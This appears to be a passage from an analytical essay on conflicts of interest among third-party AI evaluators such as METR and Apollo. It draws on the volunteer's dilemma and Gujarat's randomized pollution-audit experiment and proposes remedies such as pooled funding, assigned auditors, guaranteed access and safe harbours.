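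An evaluator can reduce this risk by making narrower claims, such as "We could not test the final safeguards," which remains true even if the safeguards turn out to be excellent.

When several organisations test the same model, each may also hope that another will raise the concern. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

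In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled a similar problem mathematically, which he called the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose N evaluators share a concern, and each gains *b* if anyone raises it. Whoever raises it loses *c*, which is less than *b*. If they all follow the same strategy and cannot coordinate, each stays silent with probability (*c*/*b*)^(1/(N−1)), and the chance that nobody speaks is (*c*/*b*)^(N/(N−1)).

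If an evaluator loses half as much by speaking as it gains from the warning being given, it always speaks when it is the only evaluator. With two evaluators, the chance that neither speaks is 25%. With eight, the number of organisations that tested Meta's Muse Spark, the chance that none speaks is about 45%.

Evaluators often test different things, so they may not have the same doubts, and confidentiality agreements can prevent them from finding out whether they do. The developer could solve this by letting them talk to each other or by making one of them responsible for passing on all unresolved concerns.

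### How evaluators are paid

An evaluator that charges developers can lose income as well as access. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, at least until the field has better mechanisms. METR relies on donations instead. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter allows either approach.

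| | METR | Apollo Research | The Forum's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from developers | None for evaluations, but free use of models | Market-rate fees | No pay that depends on findings |
| Other financial ties | No donations by or at the direction of frontier developers' employees | No grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate | No ownership by frontier developers and no other significant business with them |
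| Conflicts among staff | Reduce them where possible and disclose the rest | Exclude anyone with a financial interest in the developer | Disclose and reduce them |

METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, once wrote that METR was open to donations from AI developers' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out such donations. The founder also acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free model access as an example. Gyges argues that this access is worth millions of dollars and makes METR financially dependent on the companies that provide it.

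Donors can influence evaluators too. Gyges traces some of METR's money to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the organisation from which METR grew. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme at the research institute RAND, which Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects Coefficient always expected this money to reach METR, but concedes there is no proof.

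It is unclear which way such donors would push an evaluator. Someone who owns part of Anthropic gains if its models look safe, but someone who gives money because they fear an AI catastrophe may prefer alarming findings. METR also lists the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation as donors, so it does not depend entirely on one group. This makes losing one donor less damaging, but donors cannot replace the access a developer provides.

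### The dispute over independence in late 2026

In September 2026, evaluators' personal ties became a political issue as AI companies and the White House discussed who should check frontier models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluation groups were too close to the leading companies. Critics also objected to ties with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long funded work on AI risk.

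One of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation ended, but that does not establish when he and OpenAI began discussing the position. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials replied that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to testing models.

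In November, Bak-Coleman (2026) objected in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the Forum's 12 member organisations share staff, advisers and donors with each other and with the industry. For example, a METR board member had been a founding adviser at Transluce, and the chief executive of another member, Guidelight, had worked for OpenAI and for a charity that funds AI safety. Bak-Coleman doesn't accuse individuals of dishonesty, but he argues that these ties give the public reason to doubt them, as it would doubt an environmental inspector funded by a charity with oil money.

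After people involved with the Forum pointed him to AEF-1, its checklist for outside evaluations, he wrote a second post. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, identifies several gaps:

- AEF-1 asks whether evaluators currently work for the developer or its direct competitors, but not whether they recently left one or are discussing a job there.
- It bars the developer from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so.
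- It allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- It cannot remove the influence of future access on current evaluations.

He found people in the first situation on real evaluations. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and a contributor to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, had recently left OpenAI. His example of the second gap is Goodfire, which is now assessing OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. He acknowledges that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it.

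Bak-Coleman's criticism of the checklist is largely convincing, but AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts of interest, which could cover a job offer. His evidence for the job talks at Anthropic comes from METR's own disclosures, so readers did learn about that conflict. Disclosure still leaves the evaluator with a reason to please a future employer. The test in METR's conflict policy, which he quotes, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". An outsider probably would if someone working on the assessment were negotiating a job with the company being assessed, unless that person had only a minor role.

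The Forum's letter and Apollo's norms, which came out before his posts, address some of the same problems, particularly pay that depends on results. But Transluce's *Governance* says that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so an evaluator with an OpenAI contract leads the body that sets the standards for such contracts.

Choosing evaluators from outside this community would create other conflicts of interest. Curi reports that businesses such as the defence contractor Booz Allen also evaluate AI systems, and that Elon Musk suggested American and Chinese developers could review each other's models. Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators, alongside METR and SecureBio. In December 2025 Accenture formed a business group with Anthropic and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. The Forum's rule that evaluators must have no other significant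 business with the developer would appear to exclude Accenture.

### The Gujarat experiment

Environmental auditing in India provides unusually good evidence on whether changing auditors' incentives changes what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment conducted with Gujarat's pollution regulator.

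Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the factory and the regulator. An audit firm could inspect the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports. But the factory chose and paid the auditor, and could often buy a report for less than it cost to take the measurements.

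The researchers studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned about half to a reformed system and left the rest under the ordinary one.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | Researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | About 24,000 rupees on average, from the factory | 45,000 rupees on average, from a central fund |
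| Re-checks | None that affected the auditor | Engineers repeated 20% of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The re-checks usually took place within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, at the same places and for the same pollutants. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had engineers re-check a sample of factories in the ordinary system, without using the results to judge the auditors. They could then compare each auditor's reading with an independent one.

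Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Under the reformed system, false reports were 23 percentage points less common, a fall of about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more truthfully under the reformed rules, so the improvement did not come merely from choosing more honest auditors.

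The factories became cleaner too. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories with reformed audits. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

The researchers tested all these changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without higher pay or re-checks. They found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also warned that the results might not apply to other industries or countries.

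### What carries over to AI

The comparison between firms working under both systems is the most useful result for the dispute over AI evaluators. It suggests that critics and defenders can both be right, because evaluators may be honest and yet would report differently if developers did not choose them. But Gujarat's auditors were inventing measurements, and none of Bak-Coleman's or Gyges's criticisms shows AI evaluators doing that. In AI, the more likely problem is that someone softens a sentence or that nobody takes a concern to the board.

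Re-checks would be harder to use for AI. Engineers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again and compare the two numbers. A second AI evaluator could repeat some tests, such as whether a known jailbreak still works. But if the first evaluator cannot tell whether a model is dangerous, there may be no correct answer to check its work against. A regulator also could not reward evaluators for being accurate about catastrophes, because catastrophes are too rare.

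Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. In the first year of the experiment, 42 firms were available for work that followed a standard method. Far fewer organisations can assess whether a frontier model might escape human control, and they specialise in different techniques. Suppose four could do a particular assessment. If conflicts of interest ruled out two and the developer rejected a third, only one would remain and random assignment would be impossible.

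Finally, the law in Gujarat already required audits, and a factory that failed to submit one could lose its water and electricity. Even so, roughly 30% of the factories in the experiment submitted no audit in a given year, and the reforms did not clearly change that share. Developers that invite evaluators voluntarily could avoid an unwelcome audit system much more easily.

The White House accord and Illinois' SB 315 both let developers choose their auditors. Once Illinois' audits begin in 2028, its system will share this feature with Gujarat's ordinary one. Even when its fee cannot depend on the result, an auditor could hope that a favourable report would win it the next year's work.

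### Whether escalation has cost evaluators access

None of the 2025 and 2026 cases described earlier is a clear example of a developer cutting off an invited evaluator for escalating a concern. OpenAI even chose METR as an embedded evaluator less than three months after METR's critical report on the Hugging Face attack.

Two other cases are less clear. UK AISI did not get Anthropic's latest model before its September release, reportedly because of a White House request. Apollo's public dispute with OpenAI over the scope of its assessment began only in December, so it is too early to know whether OpenAI will invite Apollo back.

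There are clearer examples of people losing access after publishing unwelcome research, but they involve neither invited evaluators nor catastrophic risk. Around the start of 2024, the image-generation company Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its model could closely reproduce film stills, and banned him again when he opened a new account. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform. Facebook said they had violated users' privacy by collecting data without permission, while the researchers said the company wanted to silence them.

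The shortage of known cases of retaliation against invited evaluators is weak evidence that they are safe from it. The public seldom learns that a developer has declined to renew a contract, and it doesn't learn of an evaluator that stays silent to keep its access. OpenAI also chose METR when the public and the White House were watching how companies treated outside evaluators, and it might have been less generous under less scrutiny.

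### Remedies and what they cost

Pooled funding would stop an evaluator's income from depending on one developer. The PCAOB, which oversees US auditors, is funded in roughly this way, with most of its budget coming from fees that the law imposes on public companies and brokers. AI developers could pay into a fund that an independent body distributed to evaluators. But whoever controlled the fund would gain power over the evaluators. If that were the US government, officials who distrust METR's connections could stop paying it. A fund also wouldn't protect evaluators from losing access.

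An outside body could also assign evaluators to developers, as the researchers did with auditors in Gujarat. This would do more to weaken a developer's influence, because evaluators could no longer attract extra clients by being lenient. Developers would have to give evaluators they had not chosen access to some of their most sensitive systems, so the body would need to check each evaluator's security and expertise. The Forum would be poorly suited to this role while its members competed for the work.

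Guaranteed access is the most direct way to address an evaluator's fear of not being invited back. A developer could sign a contract giving an evaluator access to its next five major models, which it could end only for a serious breach confirmed by someone independent. The developer might then have to keep working with a mediocre evaluator. The developer could also keep its formal promise while answering the evaluator's questions slowly. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for funding that continues after unflattering findings and "prompt and unfiltered communication" with companies' boards, but does not specify a minimum term of access.

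Cooling-off periods limit moves between evaluators and developers. *PNAS*, one of the journals Bak-Coleman cites, requires disclosure of competing interests from the previous 48 months. Evaluators could easily adopt the same disclosure rule. A 48-month ban on evaluating would be much harder to adopt, because in December 2026 it would exclude anyone who had worked for a frontier developer at any point since about a week after ChatGPT's release.

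Restricting moves from evaluators to developers could make recruitment harder, because METR already competes with AI companies for researchers. A narrower rule could remove people from an evaluation once they began discussing a job with the developer, and bar them from working there for a year afterwards. US law has a similar one-year rule for auditors who take certain senior jobs at a client.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers offer two **safe harbours** to people who test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them, and the technical one is a promise not to suspend their accounts. Independent reviewers could help decide who qualifies for the technical safe harbour. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

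Companies can now also make such promises by signing the EU Code, which bans retaliation against evaluators of released models. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting software flaws, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it.

In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law against bypassing digital locks. It concluded that the researchers' problems came mostly from companies' terms of service and account suspensions, which the exemption would not have changed.

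A safe harbour helps an independent researcher more than an invited evaluator, because a developer can keep a promise not to sue or suspend anyone and still refuse to share its next unreleased model with the evaluator. To protect invited evaluators, a duty to escalate would have to come with guaranteed access or with compulsory evaluations by someone the developer did not choose.

Even if audits were compulsory, an evaluator that had to report only the dangers it found could protect its next contract by not looking very hard, as some of Gujarat's auditors apparently did when they skipped measurements. Requiring it to report missing evidence would help, but it could still choose not to ask for the evidence. Illinois could reduce the incentive to avoid finding dangers before the first audits in 2028 by letting a state agency assign auditors from an approved list and having a second auditor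 repeat a sample of each auditor's work.
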